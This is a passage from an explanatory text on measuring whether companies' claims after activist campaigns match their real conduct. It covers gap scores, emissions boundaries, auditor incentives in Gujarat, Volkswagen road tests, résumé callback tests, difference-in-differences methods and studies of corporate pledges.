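standardised value = (company's value − average of all companies) / standard deviation

gap score = standardised claims − standardised conduct

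Suppose clothing companies make an average of 20 safety claims a year, with a standard deviation of 10. On average, inspectors find no locked exits in 80 per cent of a company's supplier factories, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two companies might then look like this:

| | Claims | Factories with no locked exits | Standardised claims | Standardised conduct | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
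| Company A | 40 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Company B | 10 | 60% | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Company A talks a lot and has safer factories than most. Company B says little, and inspectors find locked exits in two out of five of its factories. The two companies have identical scores, although campaigners would treat them very differently.

A company's score can also change because other companies change. Company C makes 30 claims and has no locked exits in 90 per cent of its factories, so its score is 1 − 1, or 0. The next year its figures are the same, but improvements at other companies raise the average for conduct from 80 to 90 per cent. If the standard deviations and the average number of claims stay the same, Company C's score rises to 1. It seems to have started exaggerating, although its claims and safety record are the same as before.

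A score of 0 means that a company's claims and conduct are equally far from the average, not that its claims are true. The method therefore can't detect a symbolic response that all the companies share. If a campaign targets the whole industry and every company makes 20 more claims without unlocking any exits, the gap scores don't change.

Researchers can publish the scores for claims and conduct separately, which would distinguish Company A from Company B. They can also use the average and standard deviation from before the campaign to calculate scores in every later year. Company C's score would then stay at 0, and a rise in claims across the industry would show up in every company's score.

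### When a rating counts policies as conduct

Even a well-designed formula can't show whether companies act on their claims if both sides of it measure claims. Abweny, Afrifa and Iqbal (2024), in *The Complementarity and Substitution Effects of CSR-Focused Governance Mechanisms on CSR Decoupling*, used an established score based on a commercial ESG database. The score is a company's result on 24 "external actions" in one year minus its result on 21 "internal actions" the year before, with each set scaled from 0 to 1. Across 2,163 annual observations of UK companies, the average was −0.279, which seems to mean that most of them did more than they said.

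But the external actions are disclosures and claims, while the internal actions are largely data on company policies. If the clothing company bans locked exits and never enforces the ban, its internal score can rise and its measured decoupling can fall, even though the score is supposed to detect this behaviour. Abweny and colleagues found less decoupling at companies with a social responsibility committee, a separate report on the subject, or executive pay tied to social targets. These companies may behave better, or they may just have more written policies.

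*Diversity Washing* gives another reason for caution. If companies that talk about diversity more than their workforces justify receive higher ESG ratings, a researcher who uses the rating as the record of conduct will find that the biggest talkers perform well. It is safer to use only the data points behind a rating that record conduct, such as tons emitted, money spent or factories inspected. Even these need checking, because a vendor may have estimated them from revenue, as Trucost did for pollution, and some records that look like measurements are falsified or poorly verified.

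### Total emissions or emissions per unit?

A company's conduct can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Suppose a utility emits 10 million tons of carbon dioxide while generating 20 million megawatt-hours of electricity, or 0.50 tons per megawatt-hour. Later it emits 11 million tons while generating 24 million megawatt-hours, or about 0.46 tons per megawatt-hour. Its carbon intensity has fallen by 8 per cent, but its total emissions have risen by 10 per cent.

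In *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure Programs*, Matisoff found a similar split in real data. He studied the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), through which investors press companies to report their emissions, by comparing power plants and other sites of participating companies with those of similar nonparticipating companies. Participation was associated with lower carbon intensity but not with lower total emissions.

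Researchers should match records using the measure that the claim and the criticism are about. Campaigners who object to a company's contribution to climate change are usually concerned with its total emissions, because the total determines the effect on the atmosphere. Intensity, or emissions per unit of output, is better for judging whether managers run their plants more cleanly, and it doesn't penalise a company for taking customers from a dirtier rival. If a company answers criticism of its total emissions with an intensity target, a researcher should record that it has changed the subject. ExxonMobil, which scored badly overall in Li and colleagues' study, pledged in 2017 to cut its total methane emissions by 15 per cent by 2020. The other three companies' methane pledges covered only intensity.

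Spending shares can also mislead. Li and colleagues mostly used shares of capital spending because totals rise and fall with the oil price. But if a company keeps spending $0.5 billion on clean energy while cutting its total capital spending from $25 billion to $12.5 billion, the clean-energy share doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. Publishing the amount alongside the share keeps this from being mistaken for progress.

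### How long should researchers wait?

Which year's records to use depends on the kind of claim. The claim "we inspected every factory last year" should be compared with last year's records, while a promise to inspect every factory should be compared with later ones. The score used by Abweny and colleagues always compares this year's claims with the previous year's internal actions, which suits reports of past work but not promises. If a company announced new inspections and then carried them out, its announcement would be compared with its actions from the year before the inspections started.

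A company can unlock a door in a day, but a new wind farm takes years to build. For slow changes, researchers can look for earlier steps such as signed contracts, permits and money spent. They should choose the waiting period before they see the results, because someone who tries waiting periods of one, two and three years and reports only the largest gap will often find a gap by chance.

Checking a company's records only from a pledge's deadline onward can also miss what the company did beforehand. Shell said it would cut back exploration after 2025, but the undeveloped area in its exploration portfolio grew by about 38,000 square kilometres in 2020. Li and colleagues suggest that the target encouraged Shell to explore faster before the deadline.

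### Which operations belong to the company?

Companies own parts of power stations, run sites that belong to others, and buy from suppliers they don't control, so their reported emissions depend on what they count. Suppose a company runs a power station that emits 5 million tons a year but owns only 40 per cent of it. It reports 5 million tons if it counts everything it operates and 2 million if it counts by ownership share. Switching from the first method to the second would cut its reported emissions by 3 million tons without any change at the power station.

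*Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP* (Stanny, 2018) compared the emissions that large US utilities disclosed voluntarily with mandatory figures that should have been smaller. For some companies, the mandatory figures were larger. The utilities had also used different boundaries and accounting methods, so even accurate figures were not directly comparable. Before calculating any gap, researchers need to use the same boundary for the claim and the record, and recalculate earlier years if the company has bought or sold operations.

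Sometimes the dispute is about which emissions to count. Oil companies' largest emissions come from customers who burn their products. ExxonMobil argued that these emissions are a misleading measure of its efforts, because selling more natural gas would raise them even if the gas replaced coal and lowered emissions worldwide. That may be true where gas replaces coal, but the company would need evidence of what its customers would otherwise have burned. Leaving out customers' emissions altogether would make an oil company look cleaner than it is. The later rules of the US registry, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), offer a sensible compromise by letting a company report reductions made by others if it lists them separately from its own.

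The clothing company also has to decide which factories to count. Suppose inspectors find locked exits in 30 of its 240 supplier factories, and it stops buying from all 30. Its failure rate drops from 12.5 per cent to zero, but the exits may still be locked while the workers sew for another brand. Ending the contracts may be a reasonable penalty, and the threat may persuade other factories to unlock their exits. But to see what happened to the workers, researchers would have to keep following the original 240 factories and report any new suppliers separately.

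## How far can audits, inspections and field tests be trusted?

Companies often produce or pay for the records that researchers use to check their claims. Suppose the clothing company reports that auditors visited all 240 supplier factories and found locked exits in only 12. How far that figure can be trusted depends on who pays and chooses the auditors, who sees their raw data, and whether they announce their visits. An auditor paid by the factory may lose a client by writing a bad report, and a factory that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. Outsiders can't check a verdict published only as a pass or a fail, but dated readings and photographs let them look for odd patterns or repeat a measurement. Managers who know when the auditor is coming can unlock the doors that morning. The same questions apply to outside testers of AI models.

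### Who pays the auditors in Gujarat?

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for inaccurate reports. But among plants that reported the price of their audit, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a full set of samples and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

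Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
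- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same places in the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

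Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both sets of rules.

The old system produced very unreliable reports. For particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Auditors also put 73 per cent of their readings just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with only 19 per cent of back-check readings.

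Anyone with access to the individual readings could have noticed this cluster, but could not have told from them what caused it. The back-checks did not cluster under the limit. They would have if plants had been spending just enough on pollution control to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could already meet.

Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings were within the limit, but auditors under the old rules reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. When audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, the readings they reported were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

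The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also expected some changes to do little alone. A higher fee without back-checks, for example, might just pay auditors more for the same invented readings.

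### Pollution fell while reported pollution rose

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the difference was in water pollutants, which were 0.30 standard deviations lower, although this estimate was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The difference in air pollutants was small and could easily be due to chance.

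In the auditors' reports, however, pollution over the two years was 0.10 standard deviations higher at plants under the new rules. A researcher who used those reports as the operational record would have concluded that the reform made the plants dirtier. Similarly, if the clothing company replaces lenient auditors with careful ones after a pressure campaign, its count of locked exits may rise even as factories unlock them. Researchers should therefore treat a change of auditor or method as a break in the data and, if they can, have both methods applied to the same factories for a while.

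The plants became cleaner but still exceeded the legal pollution limits about as often as before. The share of readings within the limit was less than 3 percentage points higher under the new rules, not a significant difference. The reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

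The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants audited under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very high. The experiment ran for only two years, and they noted that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

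### When do companies police themselves?

Many companies answer criticism by promising to find and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when such promises lead to better compliance at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

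The last result is a problem for campaigners, because they naturally target companies with bad records. A promise from such a company needs more checking than the same promise from one that usually obeys the rules. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

The finding about threats concerns only whether companies carry out promises to police themselves, so sanctions may still improve compliance in other ways. The threats also came from regulators, so the finding doesn't show that promises made under pressure from activists are empty. Short saw a useful role for activists, calling them "another source of surveillance" in Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a magazine article about the research.

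Certification has a similar weakness. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a company sets environmental goals, assigns responsibility for them, monitors progress and corrects problems. The company chooses the goals itself, so a certificate is evidence of a management system, not of low pollution.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied whether certified facilities put the standard into practice and whether doing so affected their environmental performance. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports their findings that some certified firms had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems, and that these firms' environmental performance did not differ significantly from that of firms without the standard. This gives no support to treating every certificate as an improvement, though it doesn't prove that the two groups performed identically.

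A certificate, like a new incentive plan, is only a claim until there are signs that the company uses the standard, such as problems staff recorded and fixed, or money spent maintaining the system. An average for all certified companies can hide the difference between those that use the standard and those that don't, so researchers should not rely on it alone.

### Testing cars on the road

Even a test that the company doesn't pay for can miss cheating if the company can predict the test. US regulators test new car models on rollers in a laboratory, running the wheels through a fixed pattern of speeds while the car stays in place. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect this test and use their full pollution controls only during it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and the routine checks on cars already in use did not reveal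 the problem.

The study that exposed it began with a different aim. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the research team, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use diesel cars sold in the US to show European legislators that low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible. The ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

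In the spring of 2013, Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment for measuring emissions and drove them in California on set routes, chosen to cover the varied driving conditions around large US cities. One of the cars also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, two of the three also went through laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator.

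Two Volkswagens that had met the federal nitrogen oxide standard in the laboratory exceeded it on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Some difference between road and laboratory is normal, since hills, traffic and hard acceleration affect emissions, but those conditions don't plausibly explain emissions thirty times the limit.

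The measurements still didn't show what had caused the excess. With only two Volkswagens in the sample, the individual cars could have been faulty. According to Thiruvengadam's timeline, the team submitted its report in May 2014, a voluntary recall followed in December, and Volkswagen engineers admitted to the Californian regulator in September 2015 that the cars had a "defeat device". The road tests gave the regulators a discrepancy to investigate, but establishing deliberate cheating took nearly 16 months and more evidence.

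Road measurements can also confirm that a company has fixed a problem. In *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group*, Bishop compared recalled vehicles before and after repair. Nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of fuel were 83 per cent lower after the recall, and 91 per cent lower among vehicles that had received the full repair. These reductions are much better evidence of a substantive response than the number of recall letters Volkswagen sent.

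### Sending employers matched applications

Researchers can test hiring without asking employers for data. In a matched-application test, they send employers invented applications with equivalent qualifications but different signs of race, sex or another characteristic. If employers call back one version more often, the difference measures how they respond to those signs.

In *Whitened Résumés*, Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016) used this method to test whether employers that present themselves as valuing diversity discriminate less. They created résumés for Black and Asian applicants and sent them out for 1,600 entry-level jobs, according to Quartz's *Minorities in the US who whiten job resumes get more interviews*. Some résumés left the applicant's race easy to recognise. Others were "whitened" by using a more typically white first name, playing down experience that pointed to the applicant's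 race, or both.

The Nation's *Whiteness Still Pays in the Job Market* gives callback rates for Black applicants of about 10 per cent with the original résumé, 13 per cent with a changed name, 18 per cent with changed experience and 25 per cent with both. Employers' diversity statements were not associated with a smaller gap between original and changed résumés.

In another part of the research, minority job seekers whitened their résumés less when they applied to an employer that claimed to value diversity. Since such employers treated applicants with unwhitened résumés no better than other employers did, Kang and colleagues suggested that diversity statements could leave these applicants worse off than if they had seen no statement.

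This test measures the disputed conduct more directly than the workforce figures in *Diversity Washing*, because it isolates a decision the employer makes now. But it covers only the first step in hiring for entry-level jobs, and an employer that calls applicants back fairly may still discriminate over job offers, pay or promotion. The researchers also did not decide which employers made diversity statements, so the result shows that a statement was a poor guide to an employer's behaviour, but not what would happen if a particular employer adopted one.

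The method is also much better at judging a group of employers than a single company. Suppose researchers send a company 20 original résumés and 20 whitened ones, and it calls back 2 of the originals and 5 of the whitened ones. If the company treated both kinds alike, with the same overall callback rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. To get reliable results, researchers would have to send many more applications, which would take up recruiters' time and might reveal the test.

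### Which records can a company shape most easily?

The records below run from the easiest for a company to shape to the hardest.

| Record | What the company can still influence |
|---|---|
| Its own account of its performance | What it measures and which figures it publishes |
| A certificate for a management system | The goals, and whether staff use the system |
| An audit by a firm it hires | The choice of auditor, the fee and often the date |
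| A filing the law requires | The figures it enters, at the risk of a penalty |
| A scheduled test by a regulator | How it behaves during the test |
| An unannounced visit by an assigned inspector | What it can hide once the inspector arrives |
| A field test it doesn't know about | Very little, until it learns the method |

The middle of the ranking can change with the details. A legal filing that nobody checks may be worse than a careful audit by a hired firm, and Volkswagen's cars show that a regulator's independence helps little if the test is predictable. An independent record can also miss the problem in question. Road tests don't measure emissions from the factory that built the car, and an observer in the street can't see whether a fire exit is locked.

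The most independent records usually cover few cases, while company-funded audits may cover every site. Researchers can use independent checks on a sample of sites to correct the audits. Suppose the clothing company's auditors pass 228 of its 240 factories and find locked exits in the other 12. Independent inspectors then make unannounced visits to 48 of the 228, chosen at random, and find locked exits in 6, or 12.5 per cent. At that rate, the auditors would have missed about 28 factories. With the 12 they found, about 40 factories would have locked exits, or 17 per cent instead of the reported 5. Because the sample is small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 70, but even 25 would be about twice the auditors' count.

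### Can a flawed audit still improve conduct?

An audit that misses many violations is poor evidence, but it can still do some good because a plant that might be caught has a reason to clean up. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution fell under the new rules even though auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

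But the experiment compared better audits with worse ones, and every plant answered to a regulator that sometimes cut off plants' electricity. So it doesn't show that the old audits achieved anything, or that better ones would have worked if nobody had acted on the results. Campaigners may reasonably accept imperfect audits from the clothing company if factories that fail them lose their orders. Researchers would still need the unannounced visits to learn whether more exits are open as a result.

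## How can a study show that pressure caused the change?

Suppose unannounced inspectors find fewer locked exits at the clothing company's suppliers a year after the campaign. The change is real, but the campaign may not have caused it. The government may have passed a fire law, or the company may have planned the work before the campaign began. To credit the campaign, researchers need to know what the company would have done without it. They can't observe that, so they estimate it from companies that campaigners did not target.

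### Subtracting the change that was coming anyway

A hypothetical campaign asks cement companies to cut their carbon emissions. Researchers record the average number of climate claims and average emissions, in thousands of tons, for the targeted companies and a control group of similar companies that nobody targeted.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, targets | 4 | 9 | +5 |
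| Claims, controls | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Emissions, targets | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| Emissions, controls | 100 | 95 | −5 |

McDonnell and King compared boycotted and matched companies in this way, but only on their claims. The formula for the difference-in-differences is:

effect = (targets after − targets before) − (controls after − controls before)

The effect on claims is 5 − 1, or 4 more a year. The effect on emissions is −6 − (−5), or a cut of 1 percentage point. The campaign therefore changed the targeted companies' claims much more than their emissions. Campaigners who looked only at those companies would report a 6 per cent cut in emissions, but companies they never contacted cut theirs by 5 per cent.

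The estimate of −1 also has a margin of error. If each group contains 40 companies and the yearly change in emissions has a standard deviation of 8 across companies, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4.5 to +2.5. The data are therefore consistent with a useful cut, no effect, or a small increase, and a researcher should report the interval rather than conclude that the campaign failed.

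Targeted companies are often larger than controls, which creates another source of error. Suppose targets emit 1,000 tons and controls emit 100, and both cut their emissions by 5 per cent. Comparing the cuts in tons would attribute a 45-ton reduction to the campaign, whereas comparing percentage changes would correctly show no effect.

### Were the two groups already on different paths?

The calculation relies on the assumption that, without the campaign, the targets would have changed by the same amount, on average, as the controls. This is called the parallel trends assumption, and it doesn't require the two groups to start at the same level. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together before the campaign.

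An event study makes this check by estimating the gap between the groups in each of several years before and after the pressure began. (In finance the same name refers to measuring share prices around an announcement, as Westphal and Zajac did.) Suppose the cement companies' earlier records look like this:

| Year | Targets | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before | 104 | 102 | 2 |
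| Two years before | 102 | 101 | 1 |
| Year before | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Year after | 94 | 95 | −1 |

The gap was already shifting by 1 a year before the campaign, and it shifted by 1 again afterward, so the apparent effect is just the old trend continuing. Emissions did fall faster than before, but in both groups, perhaps because builders bought less cement. A researcher who had only the last two rows would have credited the campaign with a small success.

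If the earlier gaps had been steady, the assumption would be more plausible but still unproven. Earlier data can't reveal another event that affects the targets just as the campaign starts. For example, a fatal factory fire may both attract campaigners and frighten the clothing company into unlocking its doors. In a small sample, the earlier gaps may also be too noisy to reveal diverging trends.

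A study can underestimate the effect of pressure in two ways. If campaigners write to a company privately six months before they go public, part of its response falls in the "before" period. The untargeted companies used for comparison may also improve because they fear being targeted next. Researchers should therefore record the date of the first private contact as well as the first news coverage, and check whether the comparison companies had reason to feel threatened.

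### Campaigners choose their targets

Campaigners tend to target large, well-known companies, whose troubles make news, rather than choosing at random. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. Those that fought shareholder activists received the most boycotts and shareholder proposals, and they were larger and got more press coverage than those that cooperated. Companies that did neither were the smallest and received the fewest challenges. A simple comparison of targeted and untargeted companies would therefore confuse the effect of pressure with the effects of size and fame.

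Campaigners may also act after an unusually bad year. Suppose inspectors normally find 10 serious violations a year at the clothing company's suppliers, but one year they find 16 by chance, which prompts a campaign. If the count then returns to 10, the company seems to have improved by 6 although nothing has changed. Researchers could detect this with a baseline of several years, or with controls that had a similarly bad year but no campaign.

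Researchers try to make the groups comparable through propensity-score matching. They use features such as size, profits and press coverage to estimate each company's probability of being in the group they want to study, then pair each company in that group with one outside it that had nearly the same probability. But matching can balance only what researchers measure, so they may pair a company whose new chief executive privately wants reform with one whose chief executive doesn't.

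### Do shareholder proposals backfire?

A shareholder proposal is a written request that shareholders vote on at a company's annual meeting. During the period these studies cover, a US shareholder needed only $2,000 of stock, held for a year, to file one. Social proposals almost never win. McDonnell and colleagues cite a count in which four of 1,181 proposals at the 250 largest companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. Social proposals influence companies mostly through publicity and negotiation, and a company can settle by agreeing to something if the filer withdraws the proposal.

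In *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance*, David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) found that shareholder proposals lowered companies' social performance. They interpreted settlements as symbolic because managers made deals with the filers but the companies' performance did not improve.

The decline might have happened without any proposals, because filers may choose companies whose conduct is already getting worse. An oil spill, for example, both lowers a company's environmental performance and attracts activists. Controlling for last year's performance helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if filers know something about next year that isn't in the data.

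Interpreting settlements requires a different test. A proposal usually asks for only one of the many things that social performance covers. If the clothing company settles a proposal on fire safety and unlocks every exit, a broad measure that also covers pollution, donations and product quality may hardly change. Some proposals make only the modest demand that a company publish a report, and a company that does so has kept its promise even if its conduct stays the same.

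A fairer test would match the terms of each settlement with records on that issue, then compare companies that settled with companies that let a similar proposal go to a vote. If the settling companies did no better on the issue, the settlements would look symbolic. Until someone does this, the claims that proposals lower performance and that settlements are symbolic are both plausible but unproven.

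### Do symbolic steps lead to substance?

McDonnell and colleagues treated the same kind of settlement as a sign of openness. They asked whether companies that adopt defensive structures under pressure later become easier to influence, and studied two such structures, a social responsibility report and a board committee on social issues.

Companies that had faced more boycotts and proposals in the previous year were more likely to set up a committee and more likely to start publishing a report. Few were simply doing what a proposal had asked. None of the proposals in the data asked for a committee, and although 194 asked for a new or fuller report, only three companies published their first report the year after such a proposal.

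To measure openness, the researchers looked at how companies answered social proposals. Agreeing to a proposal before the vote counted as positive, letting shareholders vote as neutral, and asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for permission to exclude the proposal as negative. With P positive answers, N negative ones and V proposals in total, the score is:

receptivity = (P² − PN) / V² if P is larger than N

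receptivity = (PN − N²) / V² if N is larger than P

The score is 0 if P and N are equal. A company that receives five proposals, agrees to three, allows a vote on one and challenges one scores (9 − 3) / 25, or 0.24. It would score 1 if it agreed to all five and −1 if it challenged all five.

The researchers then matched 77 companies that began publishing reports and 44 that created committees with companies that were about as likely to do so in the same year but did not. The two groups were similarly receptive before adoption. Afterwards the adopters became more receptive than their matches, and the difference was still there up to four years later. McDonnell and colleagues argue that a report gives critics information they can use, while a committee gives particular directors responsibility for the company's social conduct.

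In the comparison for reports, some of the difference arose because the matched companies became significantly less receptive over the same period. Even an adopter that didn't change would have become more receptive relative to its match. The adopters may also have had something in common that the matching missed, such as a new chief executive who both created the committee and told staff to stop fighting activists.

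The researchers also repeated the comparison using a social responsibility rating from KLD, a ratings firm, and found no significant change. They argued from this that the adopters had not simply become more responsible in general. It also means the study has no evidence that the committees and reports improved anything beyond the treatment of activists. The rating is a weak test, though, because the researchers had to estimate more than a quarter of its values. They left the question of real social improvement to later research.

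Nike's history illustrates how the full sequence might look. The company resisted criticism of working conditions in its suppliers' factories for years, then adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and carried out more than 600 factory audits over the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing a social responsibility report and created a board committee with four independent directors. But Nike was under heavy pressure throughout and made these changes close together, so we can't tell from its history whether the committee or the report led to anything else.

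Westphal and Zajac found nearly the opposite, since companies with unused incentive plans became less likely to appoint a separate board chair. Both findings could be right. An unused pay plan gives critics no new information, whereas a report may contain figures they can quote at the next annual meeting. If that explains the difference, campaigners should care less about whether a first step is symbolic than about whether it gives outsiders information or someone to hold responsible. To test this, researchers would need to check whether receptive companies carried out the proposals they accepted.

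### When critics ask for different things

A company may face a dozen demands at once. In the working paper *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026) ask whether scattered demands produce less substantive action than focused ones. Their main sample is 785 company-years (one company observed in one year) in which US companies had received shareholder proposals, although their description of the model gives 816.

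They strictly divided detailed indicators from the London Stock Exchange Group into substantive and symbolic. Accident rates, emissions and other results count as substantive. Policies, targets, reports and self-reported activities, such as safety training, count as symbolic. The researchers acknowledge that activities are hard to classify. They counted them as symbolic partly because, on five topics they checked, activities were more closely related to policies than to results.

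A clustering program then grouped companies with similar indicators within each industry and found three groups in each one. The researchers labelled the group with the best results "substantive", the group with the most policies and activities "symbolic", and the group in the middle on both "compliance-oriented". To check their scores, they compared them with pollution data from the Environmental Protection Agency. Companies with high symbolic scores released more toxic pollution and had more environmental penalties, while those with high substantive scores released less and had fewer penalties.

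This coding is much stricter than that of Li and colleagues, who counted a new strategy as an action. It keeps companies from getting credit for paperwork, but it can also classify real effort as symbolic. If the clothing company hires 50 inspectors, the hiring counts as symbolic until the number of locked exits falls, even if campaigners had demanded the inspectors. The labels also describe a company's overall profile relative to its industry, so they don't show whether it met a particular demand.

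Bams and colleagues measured how scattered the demands were by squaring each issue's share of the proposals, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. Suppose a company receives two proposals on labour rights, one on carbon emissions and one on animal welfare. Its score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.625. If all four proposals concerned labour rights, the score would be 0. The researchers calculated a similar score for the types of shareholder filing the proposals.

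Companies were in the substantive group in about 43 per cent of the observations. When demands were one standard deviation more scattered across issues, this share was 7.7 percentage points lower the following year. It was 7.5 points lower when demands were more scattered across types of shareholder by the same measure. Companies facing scattered demands also adopted more policies but tended to have worse emissions and accident records. Joint filing by several shareholders offset the effect of scatter across shareholder types but made no clear difference when the demands concerned different issues.

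Bams and colleagues relate a company's group in one year to the proposals it received the year before, controlling for its earlier performance. They call this an event study, but it doesn't trace targeted and untargeted companies before and after an event. Every company in the sample had received proposals, so the result concerns the form of the pressure and can't show whether companies did better or worse than they would have done without any.

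The main threat is again selection, since a company with many problems attracts many kinds of complaint. The researchers tried to get around this by using waves of proposals, in which the same activists send nearly identical requests to many companies. They assumed that a wave adds variety to a company's proposals for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Using only the variation linked to waves, they estimated reductions of 7.7 points for issues and 12.9 for types of shareholder.

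This works only if a wave affects conduct solely by making demands more scattered. That seems doubtful, because a wave also adds to the total pressure and may include demands that change conduct directly. Activists also choose which companies to include. The paper is reasonable evidence that scattered demands and weaker performance go together, and it gives campaigners a good reason to coordinate, but it is less convincing as proof that scattered demands cause the weaker performance.

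### Companies choose which pledges to sign

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge. A company that was about to cut its emissions anyway has good reason to sign, and a company with a bad reputation may sign to improve its image. If researchers compare signatories with other companies, any difference they find may reflect how the two groups already differed as well as the effect of signing.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) examines this question in the Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran from 1995 to 2000. Each participating utility chose its own commitment to reduce greenhouse gases and reported on it every year. The department did not penalise missed commitments, and utilities could leave at any time. The industry hoped the programme would make regulation unnecessary.

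Among the 132 utilities in the study, participants as a whole did not reduce their emissions significantly more than nonparticipants. But the utilities that signed at the official ceremony in March 1995 did cut their emissions more than nonparticipants, while those that joined later did not differ from nonparticipants.

The early joiners were under more political pressure in their states and depended more on regulators. They also had closer ties to the trade association and had already invested more in environmental improvements. The department had suggested that participants might later receive credit for their reductions, which gave utilities that were already cutting emissions a reason to register early. Late joiners could share the programme's good name, and utilities that stayed out risked criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the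 worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners tended to cooperate substantively and late joiners symbolically. This difference doesn't establish that the programme caused the early joiners' cuts. A utility that began replacing coal plants in 1993 would probably have lower emissions by 1997 whether or not it joined the programme in 1995. To credit the programme, researchers would have to show that early joiners' emissions fell faster than expected from their earlier investments.

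### The Business Roundtable's promise

Signing a pledge early does not always indicate a substantive response. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, issued a statement that companies should serve employees, communities and other stakeholders as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of the 181 original signatories with other listed companies, giving more weight to those that most resembled the signatories so that the two groups were similar in company size and industry mix.

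Before the statement, the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no better and sometimes worse. A company with a bad record might sign as a commitment to improve, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal also looked at what happened after the signing. They found no improvement relative to peers. They also cite research showing that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval, which would be odd if the executives had meant to change how their companies operated.

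Another 59 companies had signed by November 2022. Their records did not differ from those of companies that never signed, although the group was too small for a reliable comparison. Early signatories therefore performed better in the climate programme but worse here. Researchers can use the signing date as evidence of a company's motives only if they know what joining required at the time and what the company stood to gain.

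*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* reaches a more favourable conclusion about the same statement. It reports that signatories had better scores from Refinitiv, a provider of ESG ratings, when they signed and later. They were also slightly more likely than other public companies to stop doing business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had high ratings, but their earlier research suggests that such ratings rise with how much a company discloses and are unrelated to its legal violations or emissions.

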